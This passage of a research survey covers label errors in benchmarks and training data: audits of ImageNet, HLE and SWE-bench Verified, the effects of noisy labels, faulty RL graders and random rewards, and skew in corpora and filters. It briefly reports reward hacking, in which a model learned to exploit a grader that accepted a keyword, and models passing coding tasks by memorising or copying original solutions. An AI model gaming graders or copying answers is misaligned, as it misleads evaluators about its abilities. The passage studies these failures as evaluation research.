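On a hard question with a correct key, weak models guess and strong ones do better, so $d_i$ is close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models match it less often than weak ones do. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 0 and once at 1, and compare the average log-likelihoods:

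$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

Suppose that on a four-option question the weakest models match the key 25% of the time and the strongest models match it 5% of the time. The curve for $d_i = 0$ can follow this decline. If the strongest models instead match the key 70% of the time, the curve for $d_i = 1$ fits better. A positive difference marks the item for review.

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of them preference benchmarks, and flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then judged the labels after reading other models' arguments. Excluding subjective items, it judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabeled. It classed 81% of all 874 as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. If strong models share a misconception, this process could count a correct label as an error. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly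 changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out shared biases.

The method can flag hard questions as mislabeled. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions in the analysis, although experts had validated GPQA's questions. Land and Bikel treat the answer keys as correct and suggest that weak models guessed while strong models agreed on a tempting wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so they describe a high score as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

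Many of the errors they found came from mechanical rules for building preference pairs. In one pair, the preferred advice on business etiquette in Japan includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. In some datasets, the preferred response is short by design and the rejected one is detailed, so the rejected response may be better despite its planted mistake. Developers had copied other errors unchanged from older datasets such as GSM8K into new benchmarks.

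### Error rates in well-known benchmarks

The most widely quoted figure dates from 2021, when an early version of the study by Northcutt and colleagues put the average error rate of ten common test sets at 3.4%. The final version gives an average of "at least 3.3%", with individual test sets ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (drawings). These are lower bounds because people checked only the labels that confident learning had flagged. When experts also examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16%, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of these problem photographs showed objects from two classes. If such cases are not counted as errors, the expert figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

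Estimates of label error depend heavily on what counts as a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated ImageNet photographs and found that about 12% of the dataset's labels are wrong and that 33.3% of its photographs have several valid labels.

Newer benchmarks for language models are often no cleaner. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that annotators found fewer than half of the items acceptable in a sample from MultiWikiQA-IS, an Icelandic question-answering benchmark, although they counted language mistakes as well as factual ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

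Zhai and colleagues reviewed all of HLE. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, so the answer key's noise rate is lower than these counts suggest. The change in scores gives a better estimate. Seven models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on text questions with a corrected question or answer, and by 8 to 11.5 points on the full text set. Dividing the gain on the full set by the gain on the corrected questions suggests that the team corrected roughly a quarter of the text questions. Part of the gain may come from the review method, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence, which could have moved the key closer to what models tend to answer.

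### How wrong keys limit and distort scores

Suppose a share ρ of a benchmark's keys is wrong. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the questions with correct keys, and *w* the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,w$$

A model that always gives the correct answer has *a* = 1 and *w* = 0, so it scores 1 − ρ. With 5% wrong keys, a perfect model gets 95%. The distortion is greatest when models are close to that limit:

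| | Accuracy on correct keys | Matches with wrong keys | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0% | 94.05% |
| Model B | 96% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Model C | 96% | 80% | 95.2% |

Model B makes four times as many real mistakes as Model A, but its measured error rate is only one and a half times as high (8.8% against 5.95%). Model C is no better than Model B, but it has memorised most of the wrong answer keys, so it scores higher than Model A and even higher than a perfect model would. Vendrow and colleagues found that real benchmarks can fall in this range. On GSM8K, the share of flawed questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models.

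Land and Bikel measured something close to *w* for six reward models, which score responses during preference training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the answer keys flagged as wrong on preference tasks, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Its training data is not public, so the cause is unknown.

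Systematic errors also favour models that have learned the same errors from their training labels. After Volkov and colleagues corrected ImageNet, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on the original classes but by 5–6% for general models that handle both images and text. Some of these gains come from the new scoring, which accepts any of several valid labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed after correction, but on the mislabelled photographs alone it almost reversed. That reversal may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose those photographs using the predictions of ResNet-50, one of the models compared, which gave it and similar models an advantage.

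### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's changes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (June 2025) estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, which they called "relatively low". They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and found 14 invalid, which implies that about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. They reached the 10% figure by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

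OpenAI's own audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), led to a much higher figure. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Even if the other 362 problems in the benchmark have no flaws, 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed.

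In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some detail. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. The tests for a task on modular roots cover three separate problems that the original repair fixed, but the description mentions only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

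The larger sample explains only part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate. Brand and Denain's rate of 35% would give about 48 flawed tasks among OpenAI's 138, or just under 10% of the benchmark, so OpenAI's reviewers must also have found flaws at a higher rate. Six reviewers checked each problem, which gave them more chances to notice a flaw. The teams may also have judged flaws differently, although Brand and Denain describe their criteria as very strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the 5–10% estimate.

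Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning noted that Django, the web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. Training on the original repair can let a model pass tests that an equally skilled model would fail. General knowledge of later Django versions would also help, so this example alone doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the model's training data.

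OpenAI therefore also tested whether three models had memorized the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details that model had not been given. One automatic judge rated how much the model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks, which shows that all three had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected, so these results cannot show how much the exposure raised the models' scores.

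OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1% broken. Some of these tasks have lenient tests, which accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Both groups saw only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed lenient tests in the other tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were the most common flaw.

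The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers considered about 25% of the benchmark broken, not counting tasks with lenient tests, so a model that failed all the broken tasks could score no more than about 75%. The top models must therefore have passed some of them, by guessing the unstated requirements or by knowing the original repair. They could also have copied the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models did this using the projects' version histories.

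## What wrong labels do to a trained model

The effect of wrong labels on a trained model depends on how many there are and whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern. A network tends to average out random mistakes, but it learns consistent ones just as it learns correct labels.

### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Suppose 1,000 negative restaurant reviews contain the word "terrible", and annotators mislabelled 200 of them as positive. For each review, training moves the model's score for "negative" in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for negative, 0 for positive) and the model's current probability of "negative". If that probability starts at 0.5, the 800 correctly labelled reviews each pull the score up by 0.5 units and the other 200 each pull it down by 0.5, for a net pull of 300 units towards "negative". The pulls balance when the probability reaches 0.8, because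 800 × 0.2 equals 200 × 0.8. The model then classifies all 1,000 reviews as negative, including the 200 that were mislabelled.

To lower its loss further, the model has to tell the mislabelled reviews apart by details such as a waiter's name. This is memorisation, and it takes longer because only one or two examples support each detail. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026), Liu and colleagues named the first phase "early learning" in 2020, and Tänzer and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT, an older language model, went through phases of fitting, settling and then memorisation.

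Newer results fit the settling phase. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several listed options. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, it was 12.3 points below, and with 40%, it was 24.3 points below. A model that had learned the common pattern without memorising the exceptions would be underconfident in this way. But Khan and Misri tuned the model's confidence on a slice of the same noisy data, which may explain part of the shift.

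Early stopping ends training before memorisation sets in. Developers choose when to stop by testing the model on held-out examples. Scattered errors in those examples do little harm because they lower every version's score. But if the held-out labels contain the same consistent errors as the training data, a version that has learned those errors scores higher.

Filtering by loss also relies on the phase before the model memorises wrong labels. In the restaurant example, a correct label has a loss of 0.22 at the balance point and a wrong one has a loss of 1.61, so a cut-off can separate them. After memorisation, both losses are close to zero. Even before memorisation, a consistent error can have a low loss and pass the filter.

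A third idea is to limit how much the model can memorise. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that such methods were generally more robust to label noise. Li and Sen did not see this benefit with GPT-2. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA.

### Wrong labels, typing errors and grammar errors

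In their main experiment, Li and Sen compared errors in the labels with errors in the input. They fine-tuned three older models on restaurant and business reviews, questions about passages, and English–French translation, using 10,000 to 20,000 examples per task. To create label noise, they reversed a review's label or replaced an answer or translation with an unrelated one. In other runs, they left the labels alone and added typing errors to about 10% of the words in the affected inputs, or grammar errors to about 15%. They tested every model on the same clean examples.

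| | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy), GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions (F1), GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
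| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Wrong labels harmed the models far more than misspelled or ungrammatical input, which had little effect. With wrong labels, Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell from 94.41% to 57.72%, not much better than guessing between two labels. In translation, the two larger models lost at most about two BLEU points, even with wrong labels.

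Random labeling mistakes would probably lower accuracy less than the table shows. GPT-2's 75.5% accuracy comes from flipping the labels of examples chosen for their estimated influence on the model. When Li and Sen flipped 40% of the labels at random, accuracy was 82.3%.

Scores don't always fall steadily as the share of wrong labels rises. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with none, and its score on questions dropped to 52.2 at 30% but recovered to 73.9 at 40%. The extra wrong labels are unlikely to have caused these improvements. Li and Sen repeated the 40% run on reviews with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds gave 94.0% to 94.5%.

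Noise at this level therefore makes the outcome unpredictable as well as worse on average. If annotators flip a share ε of two-way labels at random, the net training signal towards the correct label falls to 1 − 2ε of its original strength, or 0.2 at 40% noise. The order of the examples can then matter much more. Ten-point differences between single runs in the table may be due to chance, as may GPT-2's jump to 44.0 with typing errors. Qwen2's decline is more convincing because it continues over all three noise rates, though it too comes from single runs.

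### Uniform and confusable noise

Khan and Misri's experiment shows that the noise rate alone is a poor predictor of the damage. They trained Laya on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 others from the same source. For uniform noise, they replaced labels with other options chosen at random. For confusable noise, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one to which the clean models gave the most probability. Many questions about logging in were therefore relabelled as questions about passwords.

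| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Change from clean | Clean examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 2,818 |
| 10%, uniform | 86.7% | −0.2 | – |
| 20%, uniform | 83.5% | −3.4 | about 1,100 |
| 40%, uniform | 78.1% | −8.7 | – |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.4 | about 455 |

At the same rate, confusable noise hurt the model more than twice as much as uniform noise. This can happen when a message is borderline. Suppose that, without noise, annotators would label a message "login" 55% of the time and "password" 45% of the time. If confusable noise turns 20% of "login" labels into "password" and 20% of "password" labels into "billing", the shares become 44% for "login" and 47% for "password", so the model learns the wrong answer. Uniform noise over twelve options would leave about 45% for "login" and 37% for "password", so "login" would still be the most common label.

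Each noisy result comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also chose the partners using the test messages, which can only exaggerate the damage from confusable noise. Their design doesn't show whether the errors hurt because they were plausible or because they all pointed to the same wrong option. A run with a fixed but randomly chosen partner would have separated these two explanations.

Realistic errors seem to lie between these extremes. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and in 16 of 33 disagreements on multiple-choice items it picked the confusable partner. At a 3.5% error rate, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points if errors are uniform and 1.3 points if they are confusable. Human annotators may make different mistakes.

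### Wrong labels in retrieved examples

Many systems search a pool of labelled examples for those most similar to a new input and add them to the prompt. A wrong label in the pool affects only the requests that retrieve it, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Correcting the pool removes the error, whereas a model trained on a wrong label may need retraining.

The two kinds of noise nevertheless have similar effects. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) mislabelled 30% of such a pool for Jev, another model that picks from a list of options. Uniform errors lowered Jev's score by 3.9 points and confusable errors by 7.0. Confusable errors lowered the scores of six other models by 12.6 points on average. With those errors, Bodner could no longer show that adding examples was better than adding none.

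Bodner also separated two effects that Khan and Misri's training runs combine. For 1,057 inputs that came with three correct examples, he deleted some or all of the examples, relabelled them with different wrong options, or relabelled them all with the same wrong option. Performance fell 13.1 points less when he deleted examples than when he mislabelled them with different options. It fell 13.2 points more when the wrong labels were all the same than when they differed, so agreement among errors does additional harm. This result is for prompts and may not hold to the same degree in training. The effects would also be smaller in ordinary pools, which rarely have errors in every relevant example.

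### Reversed preferences

If judges reverse a share ε of their choices at random, the probability that the preference data favours response *A* becomes

$$\tilde P = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,P$$

where *P* is the probability without errors. With *P* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the result is 0.74. The better response still wins, but the score difference that a Bradley–Terry model would learn falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

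When judges' likelihood of reversing a preference label depends on the responses, the errors can change which answer the labels favor. Suppose careful judges would prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but hurried judges reverse 30% of those choices because the longer answer looks more thorough. The shorter answer then wins only 42% of the comparisons, and a model trained on them learns to prefer length, even with more data from the same judges.

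There is less direct evidence on such errors than on errors in other labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, mentions one result from preference-based reinforcement learning. In some settings, a leading method for handling noisy preferences performed much worse when the noise depended on features of the responses, and a method with no correction for noise often did better.

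### Faulty graders

Researchers call a grader's wrong acceptances false positives and its wrong rejections false negatives. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable. If a grader accepts wrong attempts at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the average reward for correct attempts exceeds that for wrong ones by

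$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

so a grader that accepts 30% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones leaves 60% of the signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that random errors mainly slow learning while *J* is positive, stop it at zero and reverse it below zero. Their coding experiments reproduced the boundary at zero, though false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*.

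Some models tolerate a lot of random noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, where *J* is still 0.4.

The damage also depends on how the flips are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping all the rewards for up to 15% of problems lowered the score by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The formula for $A_i$ may explain the difference. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the grader wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an $A_i$ of about 2.6, which pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer. Flipping all eight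 rewards together keeps them equal, so the model still learns nothing. However, the experiment drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a real grader usually repeats its mistakes.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested such repeated mistakes by replacing some or all of the reference answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. These errors are confusable because the model already tends to make them, and during training on them it received more than twice the average reward it got on clean data. A correction for noisy rewards did not help, even when it used the true noise rate.

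They found similar damage from real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of a sample of 600 examples. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original versions than after training on the corrected ones. The word "destructive" describes these results better than it describes the 1.5-point loss at a 10% error rate.

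The worst errors are false positives that the model can learn to produce. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Weak tests for the MBPP programming exercises also accepted some wrong programs, but the model did not learn to exploit this weakness, and its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. A grader's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts the result, because training can make a rare wrong answer the model's usual one.

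### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with a coin-toss reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A coin-toss reward has a *J* of zero, so the model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with the same reward improved little or got worse.

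Their explanation involves clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, which restrict increases and decreases equally. If it has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often, which for this Qwen model included reasoning in computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of such answers rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

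Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, replied that the model was recalling the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and in 54.6% of cases it wrote out the rest word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem. In their account, clipping could still contribute, but it would strengthen memorised answers instead of useful habits.

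They then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps, and trained it on 700 problems of each length. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards produced no gain or a small, unstable one, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

The word-for-word completions are strong evidence of contamination. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. Wu and colleagues note that the model gave typical tokens in its ten-step calculations a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has little effect. New competition problems are a closer comparison, and Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on one such set, AIME 2025, though it has only 30 problems.

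Several replies to the contamination account do not answer it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but the concern is about the test problems. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports gains on newer tests without using reference answers, but its rewards depended on response format and length, so they were not random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which supports the account, traces the effect to particular layers, but it treats every question that the model got right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it tries to explain.

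The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model was much less accurate with its chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain only made up this difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of the baselines in several such papers. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved. A higher score on MATH-500 therefore does not show that random rewards taught the model any mathematics.

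Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training only on answers labelled wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

### Filtering compared with random removal

Removing examples with suspect labels also shrinks the dataset, so a fair experiment needs a control that removes the same number at random. Shevchenko and Bruches ran this control for confident learning and dataset cartography on their three Russian datasets. The scores below are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

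| | All examples | Confident learning | Same number removed at random | Cartography | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts (49,123 examples) | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| RuCoLA (8,524) | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| TERRa (2,337) | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Confident learning did far better than random removal on TERRa, but it scored only 0.013 higher than training on the full dataset. That is a difference of about four answers on a test set of about 290 sentence pairs, and each result comes from a single run. In the other five comparisons, filtering left the score unchanged or lowered it. A method can beat random removal if the examples it discards are less useful than randomly chosen ones, but keeping every example could still give a better score.

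RuCoLA shows how filtering can remove rare but correct examples. Most of the labels that the two methods removed came from the smaller class of unacceptable sentences. Sentences can be unacceptable in many ways, so each has few similar examples to support its label, which makes a correct label hard to distinguish from a mistake. The risk is highest when a class is small and varied and the classifier is weak. A control that randomly removed as many examples from each class as the methods did would show how much of the damage came from losing examples of the smaller class.

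Checking labels takes more work than filtering, but it avoids losing unusual examples. When Zhu and Kang corrected BIRD examples, they kept all 600 questions in the training set, including the unusual ones a filter might have removed.

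## Measuring skewed frequencies, associations and preferences

As the law page showed, data can be biased even where its labels are correct. Researchers can measure several kinds of skew by counting. Coverage skew concerns who or what the data describes, and association skew concerns which words occur together, such as "nurse" and "she". Filters add skew when they remove some kinds of text more often than others, and annotators add it when their choices consistently favour certain answers. Counting cannot detect a trait that leaves no visible trace in the text.

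### Counts and references

The reference for a count may be equality, the real population or what the intended use requires, and each can give a different answer. Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, none of which contains both "she" and "he":

| | All sentences | Sentences with "nurse" | Sentences with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| With "she" | 50,000 | 400 | 150 |
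| With "he" | 100,000 | 100 | 250 |

The simplest measure is relative frequency. Among the sentences with a pronoun, 80% of those about nurses and 37.5% of those about doctors use "she". Compared with an equal split, men appear overrepresented among doctors.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of times two words occur together with the number to expect if they were unrelated:

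$$\text{PMI}(o, g) = \log_2 \frac{P(o, g)}{P(o)\,P(g)}$$

Here *o* is the occupation and *g* the gendered word. "She" appears in 5% of all sentences, so we would expect it in 100 of the 2,000 doctor sentences by chance. It appears in 150, which gives a PMI of log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. For "he", the expected count is 200 and the actual count is 250, which gives a PMI of 0.32. By this measure "doctor" leans slightly towards "she", even though "he" appears in more doctor sentences, because "he" is twice as common in the corpus overall. "She" makes up 37.5% of the two counts combined, so if women held 45% of doctors' jobs in the country concerned, they would be underrepresented by 7.5 points relative to the population.

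Any of these answers can be the right reference, depending on how the model is used. A model that writes realistic stories might reasonably match the share in the population. For a model that screens job applications, the share hardly matters, because the applicant's gender should not affect the output.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. A job title that occurs twice, once with "she", gets a PMI of 3.3 from a single sentence. A more general problem is that co-occurrence counts ignore whom a pronoun refers to, so a page's topic can skew them. Many pages about pregnancy mention a doctor and use "she" for the patient, so adding such pages would make doctors look more female.

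### Tools for counting at scale

Counting words in billions of documents requires an index. If a program sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, and the program only has to find the first and last to count them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index of this kind to count and retrieve exact phrases in 45.6 terabytes of text. This makes it easy to count an exact phrase such as "the doctor said she", but for words that are further apart, researchers usually retrieve the documents and count within them.

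*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides a search tool and sixteen standard analyses, which its developers ran on ten corpora. They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open web corpus, were duplicates. This affects measures of bias, because a sentence on a thousand copied pages counts a thousand times. Researchers who want to explain a model's behavior therefore need to count the text that remained after the model's developers removed duplicates.

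### Coverage by region

Corpora usually have language labels but no region labels. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion documents from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open web corpora. Their program used only clues in the web address, such as a language setting, a known site or a country's domain ending, and assigned a region to 25.6% of the documents. Some regions had more than a hundred times as much text as others.

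British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents. That may reflect web addresses more than coverage, because British sites often end in .uk while many American ones end in .com, which identifies no country. Even among the labels in which the program had most confidence, only 41.4% matched the region the page declared. Among the least certain labels from its table of known sites, 9.6% matched. A third of the language-region combinations examined drew more than half of their documents from a single website.

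An earlier version of the audit shows how sampling can create an apparent gap. It used a subset of FineWeb that contained about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to lack both web text and benchmarks on every cultural topic. With the full corpus, the gap in web text disappeared, because the missing pages were in English. All 266 combinations of region and cultural topic had at least 50 documents, but 21% still had no benchmark among the 277 that the team reviewed. Fifty documents is a low threshold, however, and the topic labels are poor. The automatic labels agreed with the human consensus on only 22.4% of a sample of topics, and the two human annotators often disagreed with each other.

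### What filters remove

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a web corpus whose developers had filtered out every page containing a word from a block list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audit found the list disproportionately removed African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" describes a habitual action.

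Deas and colleagues extended the analysis to twelve open corpora. A classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in each as AAL. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered educational corpus they used for comparison. Their counts for C4 imply that the block list removed about 37% of the AAL documents but less than 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard AAL than mainstream English.

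The classifier makes these figures uncertain. Three AAL speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 of being AAL, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rap artists, so the classifier had partly detected a topic instead of a way of speaking. The filter comparison used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, and some of these may have been lists that a good filter should remove. Deas and colleagues' choice to compare the corpora with the US population is also debatable, because not all African Americans speak AAL, and those who do may write differently online.

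More text would not necessarily improve coverage of African American Language (AAL). The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing AAL features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the style. About 12% of the documents that the classifier selected from the filtered corpus shared eight-token phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

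Newer filters learn to recognize good text from examples, and the choice of examples can introduce its own unintended skew. The quality filter from DataComp-LM is a small classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to a set of good texts. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), that set combines synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the negative examples are random web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) inspected the pages at both ends of the ranking and suggests that the filter may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not in question-and-answer form.

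### From the corpus to the model's output

To find out whether a model copies a skew, researchers compare the ratio in the corpus with the ratio in the model's output. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this for 220 occupations, using the first OLMo model and its training corpus, Dolma. For each occupation they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. They then generated over three million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …" and kept those with words for only one gender. The average change is

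$$A = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} (G_o - T_o)$$

where *O* is the set of occupations, $G_o$ is the share of generated texts that are about women and $T_o$ is women's share in the training data. A positive value means that the model's output has more women than its data, which is not the same as more bias. Suppose that a model trained on the million-sentence corpus writes about women in 90% of its nurse stories and 27.5% of its doctor stories. The changes are +10 and −10 points, so *A* is zero, although the model has exaggerated both stereotypes.

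Thaler and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from an equal split, which for two genders is the absolute difference between women's share and 0.5. In Dolma, 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones, and the average distance was 0.25. In the base model's output it was 0.35, so the model amplified the skew. The distance fell to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.25 after preference training, the same as in Dolma. But the final model over-represented women in most occupations. For healthcare support jobs, which the base model had split almost evenly, the distance rose from 0.02 to 0.37.

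The base model's results correlated strongly with the corpus across prompts and sampling settings, but the correlation was much weaker for the fine-tuned models. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data may explain part of the difference, because male words outnumbered female ones by less in the preferred answers (an imbalance of 12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%).

### Post-training and prompts

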